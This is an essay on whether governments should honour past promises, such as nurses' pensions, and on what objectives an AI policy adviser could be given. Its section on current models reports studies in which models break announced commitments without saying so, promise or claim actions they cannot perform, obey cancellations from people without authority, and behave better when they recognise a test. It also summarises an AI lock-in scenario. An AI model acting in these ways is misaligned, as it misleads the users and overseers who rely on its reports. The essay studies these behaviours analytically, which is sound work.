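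Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and will produce goods worth 130, but there is an even chance that the government will ban its pollution and close it before it produces anything. On average it will produce goods worth 65, so it isn't worth building. If the government refunds the cost after a ban, the owner can expect 115 on average and builds it anyway, so society loses 35 on average.

This argument works well for the families on the flood plain, who should have considered that the government might not build levees, but it works badly for the nurses. A nurse who had planned for the trim would have taken a job in a private hospital, and the government made its promise to prevent that. Kaplow's reasoning applies where society wants people to anticipate a change in the rules, but someone who makes a commitment is asking people not to anticipate one.

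Later writers in this debate, including Daniel Shaviro and Saul Levmore, paid more attention to politics. People should anticipate changes that improve the law, but it is less clear that they should anticipate changes made to please a powerful group. Compensation can persuade the losers to stop blocking a good reform, but it can also encourage other groups to hold out for payment next time.

Under the English doctrine of legitimate expectations, a public body may have to keep a clear promise even if it has the legal power to change its policy. In the leading case, a health authority had promised Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled, that a residential unit would be her home for life, but later decided to close it. In 1999 the Court of Appeal held that breaking the promise would be an abuse of power. The promise mattered a great deal to a small number of people, and keeping it would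 cost the authority mainly money.

The nurses could also point to a clear promise that they relied on heavily. But there are 100,000 of them, and courts are more cautious about promises that affect general economic policy. The doctrine also can't override an act of parliament, so a government with a majority could still cut the pension by changing the law.

### Promises that nobody had the right to make

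Some commitments deserve little weight because the people who made them had no authority to bind anyone else. Thomas Jefferson made the most radical version of this argument in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He argued that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within nineteen years. He concluded that no public debt, law or constitution should bind people for longer than that. By this standard, the promise to the nurses would have expired in 2015, about two-thirds of the way through their thirty years.

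Madison replied in February 1790 that the dead also leave improvements, and that people who enjoy them inherit a matching obligation. One generation may borrow mainly for the benefit of the next, as the Americans had done to pay for their war of independence. He also worried that property would lose value whenever the laws protecting it were about to expire.

His reply fits the nurses' case, because many of today's taxpayers were patients, or the children of patients, in the hospitals where the nurses worked. It is less convincing to a 20-year-old who will pay for the pensions until the last nurse dies but has had only some of the benefit. That objection is about how the cost is shared among taxpayers, though, and the government can change that without cutting the pensions.

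The idea of odious debt sets a higher standard for the person who relied on the promise. The jurist Alexander Sack argued in 1927 that a nation need not repay money that a despotic government had borrowed against the nation's interests, if the lenders knew this. International law has never clearly adopted his rule, but it is still useful to consider what the person relying on a promise knew. The hospital managers in the earlier example, whom the government promised an extra pension for their votes, probably knew the bargain was improper, while an ordinary nurse had no reason to think that of her pension.

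A promise to wrong somebody else gives the promisee no claim against the victim, however much the promisee has relied on it. People who bought slaves in the British colonies relied on laws that treated human beings as property. When Parliament abolished slavery there in 1833, it set aside £20 million for the slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. The payment may have helped the law to pass, but reliance gave the owners no moral claim that could outweigh the claims of the enslaved. An adviser that considered only reliance would have counted the owners' losses in full.

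### What promisees can claim, and what the dead can

Most of the arguments so far treat a promise as a way to influence people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that a promise also gives the person who receives it a claim on the person who made it. Roughly, if you deliberately assure someone that you will do something, knowing that they want the assurance, and they accept it, you must do it unless they release you or you have a special justification.

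Scanlon distinguishes the duty to keep a promise from a weaker duty not to let people suffer losses because you have misled them. You can often meet the weaker duty with a warning or compensation, but a promisee can insist on what you promised. If the ministry paid each nurse the difference between what she earned and what she would have earned in a private hospital, it might cover her loss, but on his view it would still owe her the pension.

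The phrase "special justification" allows exceptions for emergencies. It can't cover every case where breaking the promise would do slightly more good, because then people could rely on the promise very little. This is a reason to keep the promise even to a nurse who would have stayed anyway.

It is harder to say whether the living owe anything to the dead. Suppose a landowner gave a forest to the state in 1920 on condition that nobody ever build there, and a city now needs the land for housing. On some theories of welfare, breaking the condition can be bad for him even though it can't distress him, because his welfare depends on whether the world turns out as he wanted, not on whether he knows about it. Many people find that hard to believe and instead defend respecting such wishes because it encourages similar gifts.

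Past people may also have been right about things we have forgotten, which gives us reason to study their views but not to follow those we have studied and rejected. Few people think we should restrict marriage today because most of our ancestors would have wanted us to.

The nurses' claim is much stronger than the landowner's because they are alive, have already done their part, and can release the ministry from its promise. The ministers who made the offer in 1996 have no comparable say. If the nurses and the public both now prefer a different arrangement, there is no need to ask what the 1996 government would have thought.

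### AI and goals that never expire

Human institutions forget and reinterpret their commitments as their staff change. This is bad for people who rely on those commitments, such as pensioners, but it also lets a society escape its founders' mistakes. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove this means of escape.

In their account, an institution could keep many digital copies of a detailed description of its goals, so that errors in one could be corrected from the others. It could also preserve AI systems that understand those goals and consult them in new situations. AI systems that don't age or change their goals could then carry out the institution's goals for millions of years or longer, if nobody outside it was strong enough to stop them.

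This argument is about what would be technically possible and doesn't show that anyone will do it. The institution would need enough power to resist every rival, and its founders would have to want their goals fixed before they understood the consequences. Copying a goal perfectly also doesn't settle what the goal requires in circumstances the founders never imagined, although the preserved AI systems are meant to help with that.

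A much weaker version of the problem could arise in an ordinary ministry. If an AI adviser gives every inherited priority a permanent weight, its advice to later governments may always lean towards the goals of whoever configured it. Officials might not notice, because the weight would be in the adviser's value specification rather than in a law that parliament could debate.

The danger of giving earlier governments lasting control over policy is much greater for goals than for promises to particular people. The pension commitment to the nurses ends when the last nurse dies, or when the last widower dies if the scheme covers widowers. A commitment to "preserve national greatness" has no such end and no recipient who could release the government from it. If an adviser's permanent instructions cover only promises that identifiable people have relied on, it can protect pensions strictly without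 giving earlier governments that control. Later governments should also be able to change the adviser's goals for the future without cancelling what people have already earned.

### Telling an exception from re-optimising

A ministry that wants to break a promise will usually call its reason exceptional. The most useful check is whether the people it made the promise to would have accepted the exception in advance. Suppose the government had told the nurses in 1996 that there was a 10 per cent chance it would have to cut their pension to 18,000. With logarithmic welfare, that offer would have been worth as much to them as a guaranteed 19,790. The government could have compensated them for the risk by raising the promised pension to about 20,235. If the exception applied in every case, the offer would have been a pension of 18,000.

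| Reason for a cut in 2026 | How likely it looked in 1996 | Would the nurses have accepted it? |
|---|---|---|
| A war has halved national income | Very unlikely | Probably, if other people shared the loss |
| A new drug lets people live to 120 | Nobody had considered it | Probably, as a later pension age |
| Poor families would gain more from the money | Almost certain | No, unless the offer had been larger |
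| The nurses have finished their work | Certain | No |

Another test is whether the reason would still apply if the nurses had not yet done any of the work. A government hit by war in 1996 would have offered smaller pensions, and the nurses could have decided whether to accept them. But a government that needed nurses would not have offered less because poor families existed, since it would then have had too few nurses. If a reason applies only once people have done their part, acting on it is very likely ordinary re-optimising.

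A fair exception should work in both directions. If the ministry cuts pensions when nurses live longer than expected, it should be willing to raise them when nurses die sooner. The change should also be no larger than the reason for it. A two-year recession might justify postponing part of the pension, but not a permanent cut.

These checks rely on guesses about what people would have agreed to, and a ministry could ask an adviser to guess in its favour. The ministry can get better evidence by offering the same exception to the teachers and soldiers it is recruiting now. If they demand much higher salaries to accept it, the nurses probably would not have accepted it without extra pay.

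The ministry can also ask the nurses themselves. Some may be comfortable on 20,000 and willing to give 2,000 of it to a family that lives on 10,000. The ministry could offer to pass the money on for anyone who agreed, and pay the others in full.

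## How current AI models handle promises and policy advice

An adviser can weigh an old promise only if it notices it, and language models often seem not to. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models an announced intention in each of six games. The models departed from it in 56.6 per cent of cases, and most of them usually did so without acknowledging it.

### Announcements with nothing behind them

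In one of the games, each player has 5 tokens and can put any number of them into a shared pool. The pool grows by half and the players divide it equally. With three players, a token in the pool returns only half a token to whoever put it in, so each player does best by keeping everything. But all three end with 7.5 tokens each if they all put everything in, compared with 5 if they all keep everything.

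The researchers told the model that it had "publicly announced" a certain contribution and what the others had announced. The model then chose its contribution privately. The researchers tested every combination of announcements, asking each question five times and counting the most common answer. GPT-5 departed from its announcement in 83 per cent of these cases. A player who always contributes nothing would do so at the same rate if the six possible announcements (0 to 5) came up equally often.

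Across all six games, the rate ran from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Qwen3-30B may have had the lowest rate because it was worse at finding the best move, rather than because it had more integrity. In about 80 per cent of its decisions in a game about shared effort, it passed up a change that would have helped it and harmed nobody.

The design made breaking an announcement easy. The prompts told each model to maximise its own payout, nothing happened to a model that broke its announcement, and the researchers had assigned the announcements themselves. A person in the same position might also treat the announcement as part of the puzzle. The finding about acknowledgement is even weaker because it relies on another model's grading of the brief reasons each model gave. All nine models are also much less capable than the best current ones.

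Even so, the design resembles the ministry's position in two ways. A government in 2026 inherits a pension promise it didn't make, and an adviser told to maximise welfare has an instruction much like "maximize your final payout". The models also took 72.9 per cent of their opportunities to gain without harming the group, but only 38.4 per cent of those to gain at its expense. Trimming the nurses' pension raises total measured welfare, so it could look like the more acceptable kind of breach. Unlike the nurses, though, nobody in the games had done thirty years of work before the model chose.

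Models bring up trust without prompting. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) gave eight models a prisoner's dilemma played once. Six cheated immediately, a seventh did so after correcting its reasoning about the payoffs, and the last declined to choose. Models noted that repeated dealings, trust or reputation would change the analysis, but a present-welfare adviser already counts those reasons.

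### Who can cancel a promise

On Scanlon's account, a promisee can release the person who made the promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI assistants recognise who has that power. In a simulated workplace chat, a colleague named Alice asks the assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when an agenda is final. The assistant promises to do it, in words the researchers wrote. Later, Alice, her manager, a person she has put in charge of the request, an uninvolved colleague or a bot tries to cancel it.

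The researchers built 1,440 such episodes and reported results for 1,080 of them. Two of the smaller models often carried out a promise that Alice or her delegate had cancelled, Qwen3.5-9B in 67 per cent of runs and Gemma-4-12B in 53 per cent. Qwen3.5-9B would acknowledge the cancellation, then book the room anyway a few messages later. The larger models rarely carried out cancelled promises, but they dropped valid ones too easily. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83 per cent of runs when an uninvolved colleague told it directly not to go ahead.

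It dropped the promise every time the manager said so. This case is the closest to the ministry's, since a minister has authority over the nurses but the government didn't make its promise to the minister. Rank mattered even more when the speaker only hinted that the task was unnecessary. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise after 86 per cent of the manager's hints and 22 per cent of a colleague's. Wei and colleagues don't count obeying the manager as an error unless the assistant had been told otherwise, which seems fair for a room booking but would be a poor default for pensions.

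A one-paragraph policy helped a good deal. It stated that only the person who made a request, or someone she names, can cancel it, and that the assistant should check any other cancellation with her. The researchers also gave five of the models a ledger for recording each promise and every change to it.

| Model | Correct with no policy | With the policy | With the policy and a ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
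| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 44% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36% | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% | 63% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 49% | 83% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50% | 81% | not tested |

The ledger without the policy stopped most models from carrying out cancelled promises, but it also did some harm. In 42 to 85 per cent of runs, the models recorded cancellations by people who had no right to cancel, and then acted on them. With more reasoning, the smaller models similarly kept better track of promises but let the wrong people cancel more of them. As in the earlier two-period example, the models needed both a record of the promise and a reason to act on it.

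A government could copy this arrangement by giving its adviser a register of commitments and a rule about who can release the government from each one. The experiment doesn't show that the adviser would then recommend keeping those commitments. Taking away Alice's room wouldn't have helped a poor family, so the assistants only had to keep track of a promise and never had to weigh it against anything.

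### Promises that nothing can carry out

A chatbot that runs only when somebody writes to it may promise a reminder it can't send. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, sent 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar help to four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When the models had no tools, 37.2 per cent of their replies promised something impossible and another 8.7 per cent falsely claimed to have done something. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 per cent of its replies, but it also graded the answers. Human checks suggest that the grading was somewhat harsh and that the small models' true combined failure rate could be nearer 32 per cent than 46.

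Telling the small models what they could and couldn't do once the conversation was over cut their failures to 25 per cent. The same information made no difference when they had a scheduling tool. Stricter instructions to either use the tool or say no reduced failures in both settings, but the models also refused more reminders that they could have set.

This poses a modest risk for ministries. An official might ask a model to speak up at the next budget if anyone proposes breaking a promise to nurses, and the model might assure them it will, even if it has no way to do so. Requests to remember something for next time were the worst category, with small models without tools failing in 82 per cent of replies.

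The feasibility check could also be useful for governments' promises, although Tang and colleagues tested only promises that the models made themselves. A model helping to draft the 1996 offer could have checked how the pensions would be funded in 2026 and whether anything would stop a later minister from cutting them.

### Advisers with aims of their own

An adviser that recommends a pension cut also supplies the estimates behind the recommendation, such as how much the cut would reduce trust. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tests how models report the information they have when their instructions give them a different aim from the user's. The model receives a number between 0 and 1. The user wants to pick that number, but the model scores best if the user picks one that is higher by a fixed amount, called the bias.

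The game comes from a 1982 paper by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. They showed that a user who understands the adviser's bias can't take precise reports at face value, so the adviser can credibly give only a range. With a bias of 0.12, the adviser can credibly say only whether the number is above or below 0.26.

The models revealed far more than that. Across 39,569 messages, the eight models usually reported the true number plus the bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. The results were almost the same whether the prompt stressed honesty or told the model to maximise its own score.

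Hasani Balyani and colleagues describe this as nearly full revelation, which is true for a user who knows the bias and can subtract it. A user who doesn't know it will pick 0.62 when the truth is 0.50. If a ministry's instructions led its adviser to understate the damage to trust by a constant amount, the officials who wrote the instructions could correct for it, but a nurse reading the published estimate could do so only if the government had also published the adviser's value specification.

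This game involves no promises. The model and the user interact only once, so the model has no reputation to protect and never has to make any statement about its later behavior. A bias stated as a number is also easier to spot and to add than the kind that might appear in a policy paper.

### Models as economic policymakers

In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) describe a way to train a language model to make economic policy directly. They connect a small model to six simulated economies like those central banks use. At each turn, the model reads the state of the economy and a measure of how economic news has changed, chooses an action such as a change in interest rates, and receives a reward. The reward is higher when inflation, output and other variables move closer to their targets, and lower when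 the action is larger.

This reward doesn't depend on what the policymaker said earlier, and the simulated public doesn't give the model an incentive to keep its promises either. Households and firms in such simulators usually look ahead, but the simulator treats the model's actions as shocks, so they seem to have no way to learn how the model chooses and adjust their expectations. Re-optimising therefore looks harmless, as it did in Kitagawa and Martinalli's setting. Each training episode also lasts only four decisions, with forecasts eight quarters ahead.

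Dubey and colleagues have published their design and some checks, but not yet any results for the trained model. In one check, they chose the actions by hand and scored them over a short horizon. An interest-rate cut in a recession raised the measured loss from 216 to 248, though its benefits might have arrived later. They plan to try longer horizons, which could capture those benefits but would still give past promises no role.

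Researchers have also used models to play the public. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) simulates thirty traders with different biases and attitudes to risk, who read the European Central Bank's press conferences and forecast interest rates for three months, two years and ten years. The aim is to let a central bank see how much disagreement a statement would cause before releasing it. The traders form expectations about a real bank's policy, but no model's reward depends on whether they believe the bank.

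Joining the two designs would allow the training described earlier, in which simulated workers forecast whether the adviser will keep its promises.

### What models say about Newcomb's problem

A model that reasoned as updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends might keep a promise even without such training. The closest evidence comes from Newcomb's problem, which is like the earlier puzzle with two transparent boxes, except that the agent can't see inside the box that may hold $1,000,000. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both boxes, because the $1,000,000 is already there or it isn't. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends leaving the $1,000, because people who leave it nearly always get the $1,000,000.

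Epoch AI describes DTBench, a benchmark of 537 decision theory questions, most written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. It has 407 questions with right answers, such as what causal decision theory would recommend in a given case, and 130 that ask for the model's own view. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that, on Oesterheld's questions, models that scored higher on understanding the theories also gave answers that favored evidential decision theory more often. Both scores rose when models had more time to reason.

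This doesn't help the nurses, because under EDT the hitchhiker who has reached the city still keeps his money, and the ministry is in the same position. Newcomb's problem differs because the agent has to choose before it knows what is in the box.

Anthropic also looked at 102 answers in which Mythos 5 worked out what functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT, or a similar theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT gave the same answer as EDT and a different one from CDT, and it always chose the FDT answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT gave the same answer as CDT and a different one from EDT, and it chose the FDT answer in 10. So the model leans towards FDT, but these answers include no case where FDT differs from both CDT and EDT, as it does in the hitchhiker's and nurses' cases.

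An informal test from early 2026, the LessWrong post *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, found that seven leading models would all leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. Two of them, DeepSeek and Kimi, switched when the larger prize was cut from $1,000,000 to $1,001. The post treats switching as a sign that a model wasn't reasoning from principle, but even a committed follower of evidential decision theory should switch. With the smaller prize and a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, leaving the $1,000 is worth about $991 on average and taking both boxes about $1,010. The post also suggests testing models on Parfit's hitchhiker, which would be a more useful test for public promises.

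Training can also change a model's views. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Kimi K2.6 became 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory (CDT) the correct theory, including in answer to abstract questions, after researchers used rewards to train it in prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. The result covers only one model and one kind of game, but a ministry that trained its adviser only on what followed each decision could unintentionally push it toward CDT too.

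### A direct test

None of these experiments tested whether a model would advise a government to keep a promise. Developers' published principles don't establish this either. Anthropic says it trained Claude Mythos 5 to behave in line with the values in a published constitution, but a model that always keeps its own promises could still advise a ministry to break one.

Researchers could easily test this directly by writing four versions of the nurses' case with the same incomes, the same budget and the same proposed trim in 2026, changing only what happened in 1996. In the first, the government promised the pension and nurses turned down better-paid jobs because of it. In the second, the government made the same promise, but every nurse would have stayed anyway. In the third, nurses relied on an official forecast that nobody presented as a promise. In the fourth, there was no promise and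 no reliance.

| What happened in 1996 | Present-welfare adviser | UDT adviser | Adviser that values promises in themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise, and nurses relied on it | Trim | Keep | Keep |
| Promise, but nobody relied on it | Trim | Trim | Keep |
| Forecast only, and nurses relied on it | Trim | Keep | Trim |
| Neither | Trim | Trim | Trim |

The UDT column assumes that the prior dates from before the nurses chose their jobs and that the nurses could predict the government well enough. Real models may not fit any column neatly, but the pattern across the four versions would still show whether a model responds to the promise, the reliance, both or neither.

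The cases have to rule out fear of lost trust as a reason for keeping the promise. Each version could include survey evidence that the trim would not affect trust. A model might still predict a loss of trust, so the researchers should afterwards ask it to estimate that loss in each version. If the estimates differ, the recommendations might differ for that reason and not because of the past.

The researchers could also measure how much weight a model gives to reliance by varying the poor families' income. With logarithmic welfare, moving 2,000 from a nurse on 20,000 to a poorer family raises total welfare whenever the family has less than 18,000, so a present-welfare adviser would recommend the trim below that income in every version. If a model recommended the trim only when the family had less than 8,000 in the version where the nurses had relied on the promise, it would be weighting a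 nurse's loss about 2.1 times as heavily as a family's gain.

Small changes in wording can shift a model's answers, so the test needs many cases with different jobs, countries and sums. With 400 independent answers to each version, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 percentage points between two versions. Some prompts should ask what would be "best" and others should tell the model to maximise welfare from today onward. If reliance affects the advice under the first wording but not the second, the advice on the nurses' pensions would depend on how the ministry phrased its request.

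It would also help to set the scenario in 1996 and ask the same model whether to make the promise. A model that recommends promising 20,000 in 1996 but paying 18,000 in 2026, with no new information in between, is time inconsistent in the economists' sense.

Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 recognises tests at significant rates, though it doesn't always say so. A short story about betrayed nurses looks a lot like an ethics question, so the researchers should put the 1996 offer in a long, dull budget file, where a real ministry's adviser would also have to find it.

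## Which objectives an adviser could be given, compared on one case

A ministry has to decide how much weight it wants an AI adviser to give old promises. A simple invented case makes the options easier to compare. A government promises a pension to workers who pay into a public scheme for thirty years, and the workers do so. When the pension falls due, cutting it would raise future welfare by 10 units in ordinary times, or by 200 in an emergency such as a war. If the workers had been certain of a cut from the start, they would have saved and contributed less, which would have reduced welfare by 30 units. If they had thought a cut only 10 per cent likely, the reduction would have been 3 units.

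Suppose one case in ten turns out to be an emergency and workers can foresee how the government will choose. Judged from the start, the possible policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Average gain from cuts | Cost of workers' doubts | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cut | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cut | 29 | 30 | −1 |
| Cut only in an emergency | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| Cut only in ordinary times | 9 | 27 | −18 |

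Five value specifications lead to three of these policies.

| How the adviser treats the promise | Ordinary times | Emergency | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it, and ignores trust | Cut | Cut | −1 |
| Counts only the future trust a cut would lose | Cut | Cut | −1 |
| Ranks whole policies | Keep | Cut | 17 |
| Carries it forward at a price of 30 | Keep | Cut | 17 |
| Treats it as a fixed constraint | Keep | Keep | 0 |

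### Counting only what comes next

A present-welfare adviser whose model leaves out trust counts a gain of 10 or 200 from cutting and no loss, so it always recommends the cut. It needs only figures that a finance ministry already has, such as incomes and the cost of the scheme. But it fails by its own standard, which includes future harms, because distrust after a cut is one of them.

Suppose the estimate of lost trust from a better model is 6. The gain falls to 4 in ordinary times and 194 in an emergency, so the adviser still cuts in both cases. If the true figure were 12, the adviser would keep the promise in ordinary times. The research on pension reforms is far too imprecise to distinguish 6 from 12.

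The philosophical case for both versions comes from act utilitarianism. In *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice* (1985), the economist John Harsanyi defines this as the theory that the right action is the one with the highest expected social utility in the existing situation. Harsanyi rejected the theory, objecting in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* that an act utilitarian would break a promise whenever doing so was even slightly better than keeping it. People could then rarely be sure a promise would be kept, and they would be less willing to do useful work for a future reward. An act utilitarian can count the trust lost through one breach, but Harsanyi expects that loss to be small, like the 6 in this case.

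Regan (1985), in *On Preferences and Promises*, replied that people can rely on a promise without being nearly certain it will be kept. In his example, Damon and Pythias agree on Friday to have lunch on Monday. Damon wakes up with a mild hangover, can't reach Pythias by telephone and goes back to bed. Regan thinks most people would excuse him. He also thinks Pythias was right to set out, because even a 50 per cent chance of company made the trip worthwhile.

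In the lunch example, the meal is still ahead on Monday morning, so each man has a reason to turn up if he expects the other to. But a pension falls due after the workers have done their part, so a worker who foresees a present-welfare adviser knows the pension will be cut. For dealings between strangers, Regan relies on reputation and legal enforcement, and says that an act utilitarian can support laws stricter than act utilitarianism. A government, unlike Damon, could repeal such a law.

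Neither version treats an unjust or mistaken promise differently from any other. If an earlier minister had promised the pension only to his friends, both would cut it, but only because the cut gains 10. The version that counts trust might keep the friends' pension if they owned newspapers and could turn the public against the government, but it would cut a fair pension for cleaners if nobody else noticed.

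### Ranking whole policies

Harsanyi preferred rule utilitarianism, which says the right action follows whichever rule would do the most good if all morally motivated people followed it in similar situations. A rule utilitarian asks which rule about breaking promises would do the most good if everybody knew it, whereas an act utilitarian asks whether this one breach would do good.

The adviser can therefore test an exception by weighing what a breach would gain against the loss from what people would have done differently if they had known about the exception in advance. A cut in ordinary times gains 10 and loses 30, so the rule forbids it. A cut in an emergency gains 200 and loses 30, so the rule allows it. The threshold is 30 however rare emergencies are, because their rarity reduces the average gain and the average loss in the same proportion. The calculation excludes the lost trust of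 6 because a cut that a known rule allows surprises nobody.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* lists two standard objections to this view, one of which is that it collapses into act utilitarianism. If a rule can have exceptions, it seems we should add one for every case in which breaking the rule would do good, until following the rule just means doing whatever is best. Richard Brandt and David Lyons had argued that the two theories were equivalent. Harsanyi (1977), in *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory*, answered that they had overlooked how rules affect people's expectations and incentives. In the pension case, adding an exception for ordinary times lowers the policy's value from 17 to −1.

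The collapse does happen when people can't foresee the exceptions. If what the government will really do accounts for less than a third of workers' expectations, the threshold drops below 10 and the adviser cuts in ordinary times too, as an updateless adviser would. Harsanyi avoids this problem by assuming that everybody knows the best rules, since anyone could in principle work them out. But many workers don't know the pension rules that already apply to them.

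The other objection is "rule worship". It seems perverse to give up 10 units of welfare in this case because a rule does good in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), George Berkeley was arguably the first to hold such a view. He wrote in 1712 that the public good should guide us when we frame moral rules but not in our ordinary actions, which restates the view more than it defends it. A government can answer, as in the debate over decision theory, that it is choosing the best adviser to have, but this answer covers only promises that people have yet to rely on.

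Regan points out that rule utilitarians can have difficulty cooperating, because each first has to work out who the others are while they are trying to work out the same thing. In one of Harsanyi's examples, 1,000 people support a measure and 800 oppose it. If the supporters are act utilitarians, each sees that a single vote is very unlikely to matter, so most stay at home and the measure fails. If they are rule utilitarians, all 1,000 vote and it passes. But if 300 of the 1,000 turn out to be act utilitarians who stay at home, the other 700 go to the trouble of voting and lose anyway.

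Ministries that use the same published value specification would recognise one another more easily. Recognition becomes difficult again when a new government might replace the adviser, because today's workers can't tell which kind of adviser will be in use when they retire.

This adviser judges a mistaken promise by whether a rule excusing such mistakes would have been worth having. If a leaflet offered 200,000 a year, an obvious error for 20,000, excusing it would hardly have reduced saving. But if ministers misjudged how long people would live, excusing them might cost nearly the full 30, because almost any government could claim to have made that mistake and workers can't check the claim.

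The adviser handles injustice less well. It counts the losses of people the promise wrongs, but it would still keep the promise if enough others gained by relying on it.

*A plethora of promises* (Cholbi, 2013) argues that, on a utilitarian account, if promises are valuable because they assure people that someone will act well, then a utilitarian must also make a promise whenever keeping it would do the most good. A utilitarian adviser might therefore recommend new promises on pensions, taxes and bus timetables, each of which would limit the next government's choices.

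### Prices and fixed constraints

An adviser can reach the same answers without reconstructing the past if, when the government made the promise, somebody recorded a penalty to subtract from the gain of breaking it, as economists recommend. With a penalty of 30, a cut is worth 10 − 30 = −20 in ordinary times and 200 − 30 = 170 in an emergency. Any penalty between 10 and 200 gives the same two answers. If the gains were 25 and 35 instead, an error of 6 in either direction would change one of them.

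The quality of this adviser's recommendations depends on the record. If officials entered an unjust promise and a just one at 30 each, the adviser protects them equally, and it ignores any promise that nobody entered. A wrong figure stays in the record until someone with authority corrects it, and that authority should belong to a court or an independent auditor rather than the ministry.

An adviser that treats promises as fixed constraints needs only a list of the promises and who can release the government from each one, without estimates of welfare or trust. Workers can easily understand such an adviser, and a ministry can't get an exception by giving it a gloomy forecast. People who distrust ministers' claims about emergencies have good reason to prefer it.

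This adviser's weakness is that it gives up 200 in a real emergency to avoid a cut that most workers would probably have accepted in advance. Judged from the start, never cutting is better than always cutting only if emergencies make up less than about 10.5 per cent of cases. The adviser also keeps unjust and mistaken promises unless the people who drew up the list left them out, so those people have to decide in advance which promises deserve protection.

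### Letting the law set the constraints

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. The agents would have legal duties of their own. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies this as the proposal's central innovation, because an agent could have these duties without the full rights of a legal person. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that governments should not give agents any government power until they have verified that the agents will obey the law even when told to break it.

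O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law to values chosen by an AI company. In early 2024, Google's Gemini depicted German soldiers from 1943 as racially diverse, and critics accused the company of building its employees' politics into the product. A law in a republic is more legitimate because elected representatives pass it and courts settle disputes about what it means. Similarly, if a developer trained its model to honour old pension promises, the developer's view of what the young owe the old would influence every ministry that used the model.

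The proposal protects a promise only as far as the law does. A law-following adviser would refuse to help a ministry withhold a pension that the law required it to pay. But the adviser could recommend that parliament change the law, even for a gain of 10 in ordinary times. If a law granted an unjust pension, the adviser would insist on payment until parliament or a court intervened.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave several questions open. They doubt that agents should have to follow every law, and their answer to when an agent may do something it predicts could be unlawful is "probably not 'never'". An agent also needs a way to interpret unclear laws. It could predict how a court would rule, but it must ignore the possibility of bribing the judge. Many of the rules that bind governments never reach a court, so predicting rulings would be little help with those.

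*Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier LessWrong post, defines the idea more broadly as compliance with "some defined set of human-originating rules". A ministry could include a register of its promises in that set. One commenter in the discussion objects that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. This objection is weaker in the pension case, because when payment is due, people may prefer a cut that would have left everyone worse off if the workers had expected it.

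O'Keefe has also argued that law-following agents could make agreements more credible. Suppose two companies racing to build advanced AI want to adopt the same safety measures and share the profits. Each may fear that the other will use its AI to enrich its own shareholders. That AI could create a second agent to earn money in secret and send cheques directly to the shareholders. The money would never pass through the company, so a court would struggle to recover it.

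The companies could therefore agree to use only law-following agents and to instruct them to treat the agreement as binding. A neutral inspector would check the agents, and any ambiguity in the agreement would count in favour of more constraint. These measures wouldn't guarantee compliance, but they would give each company more reason to sign.

A government could try something similar with a new pension scheme by letting the workers' union choose an inspector for the government's adviser. But both companies answer to courts that neither controls, whereas a government with a majority can rewrite the law its adviser follows. The argument is therefore stronger for promises that a constitution or treaty protects.

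### What the people affected could accept

Most of these specifications add gains and losses across people. Contractualists instead ask whether the government could justify a policy to each person it affects. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) adapts Scanlon's version for use in AI. An action is permissible if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Objections must be personal, individual and generic. Roughly, this means that each objection concerns what the principle would do to somebody, doesn't combine the complaints of many people, and is one that anyone in that position would have.

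The gain of 10 might come from ten million taxpayers each saving the price of a coffee, or from a few thousand children escaping hunger. The advisers that add up welfare treat these alike. Under Scanlon's test, no taxpayer has as strong an objection as a pensioner who loses a tenth of her income, but a hungry child might have a stronger one. A nurse loses less from the trim than a poor family gains, so her objection has to be based on the promise and what she gave up because of it.

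This test gives the clearest answer when a promise is unjust. The people wronged by the promise can reasonably reject a principle that requires the government to keep it, even if they are few and the promise benefits many others. A mistaken promise is harder to judge, because a worker who relied on it in good faith can object if the government breaks it, and a taxpayer who has to pay for somebody else's error can object if the government keeps it.

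Other researchers have proposed contractualism as a basis for AI alignment generally. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that telling an AI to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives it too little guidance when several parties are involved. A pension cut that helps a poor family harms a pensioner, and an instruction to be helpful doesn't settle which of them should come first.

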